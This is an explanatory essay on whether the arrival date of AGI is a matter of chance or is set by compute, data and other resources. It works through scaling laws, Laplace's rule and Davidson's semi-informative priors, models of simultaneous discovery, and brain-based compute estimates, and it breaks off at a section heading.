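# Is the arrival of AGI a matter of chance, or set by compute, storage and training data?

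## What "random", "constrained" and "sudden" mean for the arrival of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and what kind of event its arrival would be. Some think AGI depends on a discovery that nobody can schedule, so the date is largely a matter of luck. Others think it depends on having enough computing power, memory and training data.

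The strongest version of the resource view holds that a machine that matches people across cognitive work needs a minimum amount of computation to learn, storage for what it learns, and data to learn from. Below any of these thresholds, nobody can build AGI with the methods of the day. Supplies grow on trends that outsiders can measure, because they depend on spending, chip factories and the stock of recorded text. Many laboratories pursue AGI with similar methods, so once the resources exist, somebody will probably find the right use for them before long. On this view, the date is much less random than that of a lone discovery, and forecasters can put bounds on it. Because a system that lacks one requirement may fall well short of AGI, the arrival may be abrupt when a laboratory meets the last one.

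Some history fits this. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, traces today's AI to ideas from the 1970s and 1980s that succeeded only when researchers could combine them with massive amounts of data and computing power. It also attributes most of the leap between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023) to using far more computing power with the same techniques.

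But a threshold only gives an earliest date for AGI. A latest date also requires assuming that the resources will be enough once they are available, which many researchers doubt. The news site Cybernews ran a small online poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4 percent said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent said current methods are enough and 26.2 percent said they might be. A threshold also doesn't imply that AGI will arrive suddenly. We can calculate from the inflow when a reservoir will reach its spillway, but the overflow starts as a trickle.

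### How a model learns, and what people measure

A modern AI model is a neural network, a vast set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that store what it has learned. To train a language model, engineers cut text into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. The network predicts a token, and a program compares the prediction with the actual token and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This repeats over trillions of tokens. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers can be checked, and the program strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers.

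All of this takes arithmetic. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, and engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the first stage of training at six FLOP per parameter per token:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. GPT-4 took roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$, going by the figures in 80,000 Hours. The rule also shows why the resources move together: a larger network needs more memory and more compute, and a larger body of text needs more compute too.

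A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its compute, parameters and data. In its simplest form, with compute alone,

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the average prediction error (the "loss"), $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and $A$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the curve to real training runs. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05. Ten times more compute then removes about 11 percent of the error above the floor, and the next factor of ten removes 11 percent of what remains. Such curves have held over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out. Theirs is a review for the RAND Corporation; language models drafted most of its text and the human authors checked it.

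The formula predicts a model's error, not abilities such as proving a theorem or running a project. Benchmark scores have also risen with compute, but that is a separate pattern, and some researchers report "emergent" abilities that nobody predicted from smaller models. A forecaster can therefore use a scaling law to estimate when error will reach a given level, but needs some other basis for judging which level would amount to AGI.

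Better algorithms complicate the count because they reach the same result with less calculation. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a chosen base year. 80,000 Hours estimates that physical training compute grows about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute grows about twelvefold. The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines, warns that effective compute has no definite value until somebody picks a measure of capability, because "three times more efficient" means using a third of the compute *for equal capability*. The group also doubts that a single figure for training compute is still enough to determine what a model can do.

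A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found horizons of a few seconds for GPT-2 and a few minutes for GPT-4. By September 2026 the leading models had passed 16 hours, beyond the range METR could measure. Their horizons fall to two or three hours if they must succeed 80 percent of the time. The tasks come from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any job that takes a person 16 hours.

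The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The AI Futures Project models the index as rising by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in effective compute. The project's mid-2026 update put the leading score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, each tenfold increase adds about 14 points, a rough figure that combines two groups' estimates.

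### Chance, ignorance and abruptness

People who call the date of AGI "random" may mean that it depends on chance events, so that if history ran again from 2010, with different hires and different lucky guesses, AGI might arrive in a very different year. Or they may mean that the date is uncertain, so that even a well-informed forecaster has to give a wide range today. A tossed coin under a cup has already landed, but the odds are still even for anyone guessing. Similarly, chip production and some definite requirement could fix the date of AGI to within a year or two, yet the date would still be unknown because nobody knows the requirement.

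The uncertainty in published forecasts reflects what forecasters don't know. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed forecasts from a standing panel of experts who answer questions about AI. Roughly half of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half came from disagreement between experts. Neither half measures how much outcomes would vary if history were rerun.

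Possible arrival dates for AGI can span a wide range even if luck plays very little part. The essay *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* derives the whole spread from five disputes: which trend to extrapolate, whether AI can improve its own software faster than hardware arrives, how compute turns into economic value, whether automating half of all tasks is enough, and how much regulation and supply problems slow things down. Optimistic answers to three of them give 2026–2029, and pessimistic answers to any two give a date past 2040. This rule is only rough, because three optimistic answers and two pessimistic ones would give both dates. Better evidence could narrow all the disputes except the one over regulation and supply problems.

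Forecasters often express their uncertainty as a hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If the rate in year $i$ is $h_i$, the probability that AGI is still missing after $n$ years is

$$(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n).$$

If AGI depends on steady effort and pure luck, the chance that it arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, is constant. Laplace's rule is one way to try to estimate that chance from the years without success. At 5 percent a year, the median wait is about 14 years, and the middle half of outcomes runs from about 6 to 27 years. If AGI instead depends on a known resource threshold, the yearly chance is near zero until supply reaches the threshold, then high. When the threshold is unknown, the forecaster has to spread the probability over the range that supply is passing through, and the yearly chance is highest while supply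 grows fastest. The same curve can represent chance or ignorance, so readers can't tell from a forecast's shape which one the forecaster means.

Abruptness depends on the size of the last step. A discontinuity is a jump on some measure of progress worth many years of the earlier trend. If an index had been rising by 15 points a year, a model that beat its predecessor by 15 points overnight would be one year ahead of trend, and a ten-year discontinuity would require a jump of 150 points. Abruptness is different from "takeoff", which usually means the speed of progress *after* human-level AI. A laboratory could reach AGI gradually and then progress quickly, or reach it in one jump and then stall. Sarma and colleagues give two definitions of takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and calls minutes to days "fast". The AI researcher Paul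 Christiano uses economic growth, and calls takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one.

How predictable the date is and how sudden the arrival is can vary separately, which leaves four cases:

| Date | Arrival | A familiar example | The AGI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Sudden | The first nuclear test, as its builders saw it in spring 1945 | A planned training run crosses a known threshold, and the new model does what its predecessor could not |
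| Predictable | Gradual | Online shopping's share of retail, once its growth had settled | Capability climbs by a steady number of points a year until it passes an agreed mark |
| Unpredictable | Sudden | The discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 | Somebody finds the missing idea while an overhang exists: more compute than AGI needs, idle for want of a method |
| Unpredictable | Gradual | Self-driving cars, which improved for years while forecasts of their completion kept failing | Weak spots close one at a time, each after an unknown delay |

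The nuclear example comes from *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, an essay from about 2023. It contrasts the Trinity test, at 5:29 a.m. on 16 July 1945, with the rise of e-commerce, and predicts that AGI will resemble e-commerce. Nuclear weapons also appear twice in the table because nobody in 1935 could have predicted the date of the bomb, but its builders could ten years later, once physicists had worked out how much material a chain reaction needs and could track how fast the reactors made it. AI also has visible production figures, but there is no accepted theory of how much AGI requires. "Biological anchors" are one attempt to estimate that amount, based on the human brain.

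### Which AGI?

None of this gives a date without a definition of AGI. If the definition requires human-level work at no greater cost than a human, the date can be years later than if a laboratory demonstration is enough. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* gives the example of a first AGI that costs $1,000 an hour to run. If running costs fall tenfold every two years, as the essay estimates, that system would take six years to reach $1 an hour.

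The wording of the question matters even more. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap is real, since an ability can exist in a laboratory long before businesses use it; American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains. But one could reasonably expect the two dates to be closer, so some of the gap probably reflects how respondents reacted to the phrasing.

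Graded definitions give AGI no single arrival date, because the date depends on where someone draws the line. Sarma and colleagues describe one scheme that scores models against the abilities of a well-educated adult, with GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent. Vague definitions are a bigger problem. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual industry review, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to score that prediction. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3 percent of the researchers said that AGI already exists.

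Some forecasters avoid the problem by choosing a narrower target. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. An Automated Coder is much less than AGI, but people could at least agree on whether it had arrived.

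### How far apart the forecasts are

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AGI could arrive within two to three years, which Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* gives as 2028 or 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the expert panel's median forecast in spring 2026 was 2050. That date assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

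Differences in definition don't seem to explain this gap. As Lee summarises it, the panel's definition is strict on quality but lenient on price, since AGI must beat top-decile experts at 90 percent of non-physical work but can cost up to five times as much as a human. Hassabis asks for the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his proposed test, which looks even harder. A system would be trained only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity.

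There are reasons to discount both dates. Hassabis runs a company that is trying to build AGI, and Tom's Guide reports that he has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments take the technology seriously. Forecasters outside the companies have lately underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. But these predictions were about near-term progress, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI.

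The two dates also imply very different things about what is missing. At twelvefold growth a year, effective compute would increase by between two and a little over three orders of magnitude in two to three years. If Hassabis is right, and only resources are missing, AGI needs no more than that increase over today's systems. At the same rate, effective compute would grow by about 26 orders of magnitude by 2050, though 80,000 Hours expects the growth of both chips and research staff to slow around 2030. So a date of 2050 makes sense only if growth slows sharply, or if AGI needs something that more compute does not supply.

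## Arrival as a chance discovery

If AGI needs something that more compute does not supply, the missing piece is presumably an idea, and the date of arrival depends on when somebody has it. The simplest model gives every year of research the same unknown chance $p$ of producing AGI, so a failed year does not raise the chance of success in later years. A forecaster can still learn something about $p$ from the number of years that have already failed.

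### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to do this for a stranger question. How confident should somebody be that the sun will rise tomorrow, if all they know is that it has risen every day so far? His answer starts from complete ignorance: before the first trial, every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Now suppose that $n$ trials fail. A given value of $p$ produces $n$ failures in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$, so large values of $p$ lose nearly all their weight and small values gain it. Rescaled so that the total is one, the weight on each value is $(n+1)(1-p)^n$, and the average is

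$$E(p)=\int_0^1 p\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp=\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, and then taking the fraction of successes, gives the same answer.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI. He started the count in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. That gives 64 failed years by the start of 2020 and a chance of 1/66 for the next year. For a longer period, we multiply the chances of failure year by year. Each is slightly higher than the last, because another failed year has joined the record, and most of the terms cancel:

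$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}\cdot\frac{n+2}{n+3}\cdots\frac{n+m}{n+m+1}=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

With $n=64$ and $m=16$, the chance of continued failure is 65/81, which leaves about 20 percent for AGI by 2036.

At the start of 2027 the count of failures will be 71, unless AGI arrives before then. The chance of arrival during 2027 will be 1/73, and the chance within ten years will be $1-72/82$, or about 12 percent. Most of the fall from 20 to 12 percent comes from the shorter period, not from the seven additional failures. At the start of 2020 the ten-year chance was already only 13 percent, and after several dozen failures, one more barely changes the estimate. The median wait from 2027 is 72 years, about as long as the field has existed.

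Davidson thinks that the 20 percent is too high because the rule starts from an absurdly optimistic assumption. With no failures on record it gives 1/2, so the researchers at Dartmouth should have seen a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which it shouldn't. The ten-year chance rises to 99 percent if a trial lasts a month instead of a year, and falls to 83 percent if it lasts two years. He gives the example of somebody who sees a month-old building and guesses that it will stand for another month. Most buildings last much longer than that, and most ambitious research projects take much longer than a year.

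### A better-informed starting point

Davidson keeps the constant, unknown chance but replaces Laplace's starting assumption with one based on other research projects. He calls the result a "semi-informative prior", where a prior is the probability someone assigns before considering the detailed evidence. It takes four inputs: the chance that the first trial succeeds, the number of "virtual successes", the date from which trials are counted, and the definition of a trial.

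The number of virtual successes controls how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. If the first-trial probability is $1/N$ and there are $v$ virtual successes, then after $n$ failures

$$E(p)=\frac{1}{N+n/v}.$$

Laplace's rule is the case $N=2$, $v=1$. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Epoch AI's guide to the report, gives an example with a starting chance of 1/100. After 100 failures the estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Somebody who has seen many similar problems should use more virtual successes than somebody who has little idea how hard the problem is. Davidson prefers a value of $v$ between 0.5 and 1. With 0.1, fifty failures would cut the estimate from 1/100 to 1/600, which he considers far too large a drop, since fifty years of failure is unsurprising at 1 percent a year.

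The first-trial probability affects the answer most. To estimate it, Davidson listed 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers eventually reached, with a median time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he took a 25 percent chance of success within a century as a conservative estimate, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/300. Mathematicians resolve notable open conjectures at a rate of about 1/170 a year, though he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. If history contains two technological changes as transformative as AGI would be, the first-trial probability should be below 1/130. He considers all these arguments fairly weak and settles on 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

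This formula gives a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036, assuming one virtual success and a start in 1956. (Epoch AI mistakenly gives 4 percent as the first-trial probability.) The same formula, applied at the start of 2027, gives a 2.6 percent chance by the end of 2036.

On this model, researchers' often-cited failure to deliver the human-level AI they have promised since the 1950s lowers the chance of AGI only slightly. Sixty-four years without success reduce the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who gave AGI a tiny chance in 2020 could not justify it mainly by that record. They would have to think that a reasonable person in 1956 should already have expected the project to take many centuries, or rely on evidence that the model leaves out.

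The start date has only a modest effect on the estimate if each year is weighted by its technological progress. People have wanted to automate their work since ancient times, so the count could begin in 5000 BC. Because ancient years contained very little progress, Davidson's weighting makes the whole period before 1956 equal to about 139 modern years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4 percent to 3 percent. Counting every year equally would cut it to 0.2 percent.

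### Years, researchers or compute

Counting calendar years treats 1957, when very few people worked on AI, as equal to 2020. Davidson therefore tries two other definitions of a trial. One is a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. The other is a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI requires. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years then carries the same chance of success as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

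| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the compute of the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

*Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, made with data to 2020.*

The researcher-year estimate is higher because AI research has grown unusually fast. Davidson sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the long-run average for American research, would get the same estimate whether trials are counted in researcher-years or calendar years. The number of AI papers grew by about 11 percent a year, so each calendar year contained more trials than it would have at 4.3 percent growth.

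Compute has grown much faster still. A year in which the largest training run quadruples contains $\ln 4/\ln 1.01$, or about 139, increases of 1 percent. Davidson's figures start with the compute a dollar bought in 1956 and end with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for about $4.6 million. They imply an average of about 64 increases a year. A year of fourfold growth, which is 80,000 Hours' estimate of the recent rate, therefore counts for more than two average years, while a year in which the largest run did not grow would count for nothing. The compute version thus moves probability into periods of fast growth, whereas counting by calendar years would spread it almost evenly.

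The compute version therefore needs a good forecast of compute, and Davidson used two. In the cautious one, spending on the largest training run reached $100 million by 2036 and the price of compute fell a hundredfold, so the largest run used about 2,200 times as much compute as GPT-3. GPT-4 had already used roughly 67 times as much by 2023. At fourfold growth a year, the 2,200-fold increase takes five and a half years instead of sixteen.

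Fast growth explains only part of the gap between 4 and 15 percent, though. The compute version gives about 10 percent when it uses the same first-trial probability as the researcher-year version. The rest of the gap comes mostly from comparisons with the brain, which suggest that AI systems have only recently used enough compute to have a serious chance of reaching AGI. If that is right, the failures of the 1960s should hardly lower the estimate.

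Davidson gives the three definitions equal weight and assigns a 10 percent probability to AGI being impossible. His overall estimate is an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

### Does the model fit AI research?

An obvious complaint is that there was never a meaningful first trial to assign a number to. Neither one programmer in 1957 nor a thousand could have built AGI by trying a lucky program. Early attempts at most inventions had essentially no chance of success, and the odds rose as people assembled the parts, so a constant $p$ is wrong.

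Davidson agrees that the assumption is false, but argues that it doesn't matter much. A forecaster can start the count later, once success had become possible. Or they can divide AGI into several independent parts that must all be completed, each with its own unknown chance of success. This makes early success very unlikely, as it should be. But if we hold the chance of AGI within the first hundred years fixed at about 25 percent, the chance by 2036 rises only from 4.2 percent with one part to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred. It rises because, with the hundred-year total fixed, a lower chance in the early years means a higher chance later.

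This reply works only for somebody who has no idea how many parts remain. Davidson also calculates the chance of AGI by 2036 when the number is known. Applying Laplace's rule to each part, which is generous, gives 20 percent if one part remains, 4 percent if two remain, and 0.8 percent if three remain. So a researcher who believes that AGI needs three unrelated breakthroughs, none of them close, should put the near-term chance far below Davidson's 8 percent. If the breakthroughs are related, so that solving one makes the others easier, the drop is much smaller. The disagreement about missing ideas therefore matters far more than the choice of prior.

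The model also requires a clear line between success and failure, whereas AI systems can be closer to or further from AGI. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the graded scheme that Sarma and colleagues describe, but a forecaster using the model records both as failures. Davidson replies that forecasters can account for the definition of AGI when they choose precedents, since a chess program and a superintelligent machine call for different ones. He concedes that his judgments are too rough to reflect small changes in the definition. That is a problem if AGI arrives by degrees, because two reasonable definitions could then be met years apart while the model gives the same odds for both. The model also assumes an abrupt arrival by treating each trial as either a success or a failure, so it can't be evidence that the arrival will be abrupt.

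A more serious limitation is the evidence Davidson leaves out. He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956 and received only annual reports of how many people worked on AI, how much compute they used, and whether they had succeeded. This person would not know that language models exist. The omission is deliberate, because the estimate is meant as a starting point. Davidson says that people should rely on it less the more they trust direct evidence of progress, and that the method is least useful where somebody can measure how much progress is still needed and how fast it is being made. He also shows how to account for systems in 2020 being plainly years from AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8 to 4.6 percent.

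That was a sensible correction in 2021. By 2026 there is far more direct evidence, including several years of measured time horizons and benchmark scores, and a forecaster who ignores it discards most of what people have learned. The estimate is still a useful check on extreme confidence. Someone who puts the chance of AGI within a decade at one in a thousand needs specific evidence that it is far away, because the general difficulty of research doesn't justify a number that low.

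None of this shows that luck decides when AGI arrives. Davidson describes his probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief and denies that they are objective chances. He also points out that one can drop the trials and treat the same curve as a spread of guesses about how much effort AGI requires. The history of how people have made discoveries is better evidence of how much luck matters.

### Szilard's walk

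The most common example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed hopes of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London the next day and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out walking. If an atom hit by one neutron released two, each of those could release more from other atoms, and the reaction would grow by itself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells the story in *Human Compatible* (2019) to warn against betting that nobody will have the decisive idea. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, cites Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 thought a chain reaction in uranium very unlikely and three years later ran the first one.

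These examples show that experts can be wrong better than they show that the date of a discovery is random. Rutherford was among the people best placed to know what was possible, and he was still mistaken. Szilard could not have had his idea much earlier, because it depended on the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered only about a year and a half before, in 1932.

Luck played a larger part in the next step. Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. In 1934 Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and almost certainly split it, but thought they had made heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the atoms might have broken apart, but hardly anyone followed this up. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence in December 1938. If the experiment had been slightly different, or if someone had pursued Noddack's suggestion,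 physicists could have discovered fission four years earlier. Once fission was discovered, progress was hard to stop. By the spring of 1939, groups in Paris and New York had measured the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs.

So chance moved the date by years, but for most of the preceding century physics was not advanced enough to make the discovery possible. Szilard had the idea in an afternoon, but a working reactor took nine more years and a bomb nearly twelve, and most of the later work was industrial. Similarly, someone could suddenly have the central idea for AGI and still need years to build it.

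### Simultaneous discovery

One famous case can't show how much luck matters in general. A better test is to ask what would have happened without the discoverer. If discoveries depend on rare individuals, removing one should delay the discovery for a long time, but if they depend on conditions many people share, someone else should make it at about the same time.

Different people often make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted telephone designs to the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 such cases and argues that an invention becomes close to inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts and enough capable people. Robert Merton, who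 had studied 264 multiple discoveries with his colleague Elinor Barber, went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern, and that many discoveries credited to one person look unique only because rivals read the announcement and abandoned their own work.

This evidence seems to count heavily against chance, but Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who studies creativity, showed from the late 1970s that chance alone also produces multiples. Suppose that a thousand researchers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular idea, independently of each other. On average one of them finds it. The number who actually do follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events. With a mean of $\mu$, the chance of exactly $k$ discoverers is

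$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}.$$

With $\mu=1$, 37 percent of ideas have no discoverer, 37 percent have one, 18 percent have two, 6 percent have three and 1.5 percent have four. So 26 percent of ideas have two or more discoverers, although none of these discoveries was inevitable. Of the ideas that somebody finds, 42 percent are multiples.

The model fits surprisingly well. It predicts that about 70 percent of multiples should be pairs and 23 percent triples. Of the 264 multiples in Merton's collection, 179 (68 percent) were pairs and 51 (19 percent) were triples. However, the collection includes more discoveries with five or more independent discoverers than the model predicts, perhaps because some ideas attract many more people than others.

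Simonton's result means that simultaneous discovery can't prove inevitability. The short gap between rival discoveries is also weaker evidence of inevitability than it seems. Once somebody publishes, everybody else stops looking, so we can only observe repeat discoveries that happened close together.

But the model doesn't show that discoveries could have come at any time, either. It counts how many people find an idea during a period when finding it is possible. Nobody built a telephone in 1600 because nobody had a battery or understood how a current could carry a signal. The electric light bulb shows both the need for earlier technology and the role of chance. Humphry Davy made metal glow with a current at the start of the nineteenth century, and inventors were patenting bulbs decades before Thomas Edison. Joseph Swan in England and Edison in the United States made good bulbs at almost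 the same time in the late 1870s, after vacuum pumps had improved. Yet Edison searched for a filament largely by trial and error, testing thousands of plant fibres, and which fibre he tried next was close to luck.

### Preconditions plus a random wait

The two views fit together if we split the date into two parts. Let $T_0$ be the date when the preconditions are in place, which may include enough compute, data and earlier ideas. After $T_0$, suppose that $n$ laboratories look for the last piece independently, each with a hazard rate of $\lambda$ a year. The chance that one laboratory is still without success after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the chance that all of them are is $e^{-n\lambda t}$. The average wait is the area under that curve, and the expected date of arrival is

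$$E(T)=E(T_0)+\frac{1}{n\lambda}.$$

If one laboratory has a hazard rate of 20 percent a year, the average wait is five years and the median is three and a half, but the wait has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding eleven and a half years. With five independent laboratories at the same rate, the average wait is one year, the median is about eight months, and the wait has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 2.3 years. Simonton's formula is consistent with these figures. Over five years, the five laboratories would make $n\lambda t=5$ discoveries on average if none stopped when another succeeded, and the chance of no discoveries is under 1 percent.

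Competition can therefore make the date much less random without making any single laboratory more reliable, but it does not reduce uncertainty about $T_0$. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of $T_0$ has a standard deviation of ten years. If the wait is independent of $T_0$, the standard deviation of the arrival date is 11.2 years with one laboratory and 10.05 years with five. With five, almost all of the uncertainty is about the preconditions, and better information could reduce it.

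This argument depends on $\lambda$, which nobody has measured for AGI. If each of five laboratories had a 1 percent chance of success a year, the average wait would still be twenty years, and luck would matter more than the preconditions. The history of invention gives some reason to expect shorter waits when many well-funded people want the same thing, but physicists overlooked fission for four years, which shows that a whole field can miss a discovery it already has evidence for. Some researchers think present hardware would be enough with the right insight. If so, the hardware precondition has been met, and a forecast of AGI has to estimate how long that insight will take.

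Five laboratories are not five independent chances, because they read the same papers, hire from each other and train similar networks on similar chips. A partial result from one laboratory can raise the hazard rate of all the others, but they can also share a mistake, as the physicists of 1934 did.

Suppose there are even odds that the approach all five laboratories share can lead to AGI. If it can, each laboratory has a hazard rate of 40 percent a year, and if it can't, each has a rate of zero. Each laboratory's average rate still starts at 20 percent. But the chance that none of the five has AGI after five years is now about 50 percent, compared with less than 1 percent if the laboratories were independent. Adding a sixth laboratory with the same approach would barely change that number, but adding one with a different approach could change it more.

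## How a compute requirement would set the date

If compute is the only precondition still missing, $T_0$ depends on how much effective compute AGI requires and how fast the supply grows. Nobody knows the requirement to within a factor of a thousand. But supply has been growing so fast that even a very poor estimate gives a fairly narrow range of dates.

### From a requirement to a date

Let $C_0$ be the effective compute of today's largest training run and $R$ the amount that AGI requires. If effective compute grows by $g$ orders of magnitude a year, the largest run after $t$ years uses $C_0 \times 10^{gt}$. It reaches $R$ after

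$$T=\frac{\log_{10}R-\log_{10}C_0}{g}$$

years. A forecaster who doesn't know $R$ can put a bell curve on $\log_{10}R$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ orders of magnitude. Dividing a quantity by a constant divides its standard deviation by the same constant, so the standard deviation of the date is

$$\mathrm{SD}(T)=\frac{\sigma}{g}.$$

In an illustrative case, the best guess for $R$ is four orders of magnitude above today's effective compute, and $\sigma$ is 3. This gives a two-thirds chance that AGI needs between ten times and ten million times what the largest training run uses now. Physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows fifteenfold, slightly faster than the twelvefold that 80,000 Hours estimates, and $g=\log_{10}15\approx1.18$. The median date is then $4/1.18\approx3.4$ years away, with a standard deviation of about 2.5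 years.

At this rate, a tenfold mistake about $R$ moves the date by only ten months. If compute doubled every two years, the classic pace of Moore's law, $g$ would be 0.15 and the same mistake would move the date by more than six years. The same bell curve would then give a median of 27 years and a standard deviation of 20, even though the forecaster knows just as much about AGI in both cases.

The bell curve also puts a 9 percent chance on requirements that today's largest run already meets. If AGI arrived as soon as a training run had enough compute, we could rule those out, because AGI hasn't arrived. The median then moves to 3.7 years, the standard deviation falls to 2.2 years, and the middle 80 percent of outcomes run from about 1 to 7 years. The chance of arrival is 9 percent in the first year. If AGI still hasn't arrived, the chance rises to 14 percent in the second year and 21 percent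 in the third. Under Laplace's rule, the yearly chance instead falls a little after each year without AGI.

The calculation leaves only a 0.5% chance that AGI takes more than ten years. That is far too confident for someone who started out knowing so little, and it results from assuming that compute keeps growing at a constant rate and that AGI needs only compute. If compute growth slowed, the later dates in the range would be delayed the most.

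### The brain as hardware

The oldest estimates of $R$ come from the brain, the only known machine that does what AGI is supposed to do. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer programs that did similar image processing, and scaled the result up to the whole brain. His 1988 estimate was about $10^{13}$ operations a second. The inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second, which gives $2\times10^{16}$. Each then extended the trend in computer prices until it reached his number. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s.

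Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, uses several methods to estimate the compute required. One counts the signals passing through synapses, the junctions between neurons. The brain has roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and each handles a signal about once every one to ten seconds. If processing each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain does between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP a second. Carlsmith compared this range with estimates based on the retina, the amount of communication between neurons, and physical limits on how much computing the brain's energy supply allows. He thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP a second is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed at less than 10 percent.

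An Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP a second. So if Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a laboratory can now buy a chip with the brain's raw speed for tens of thousands of dollars. This hasn't produced AGI, presumably because nobody has yet trained the right network to run on it.

### The compute to train a brain

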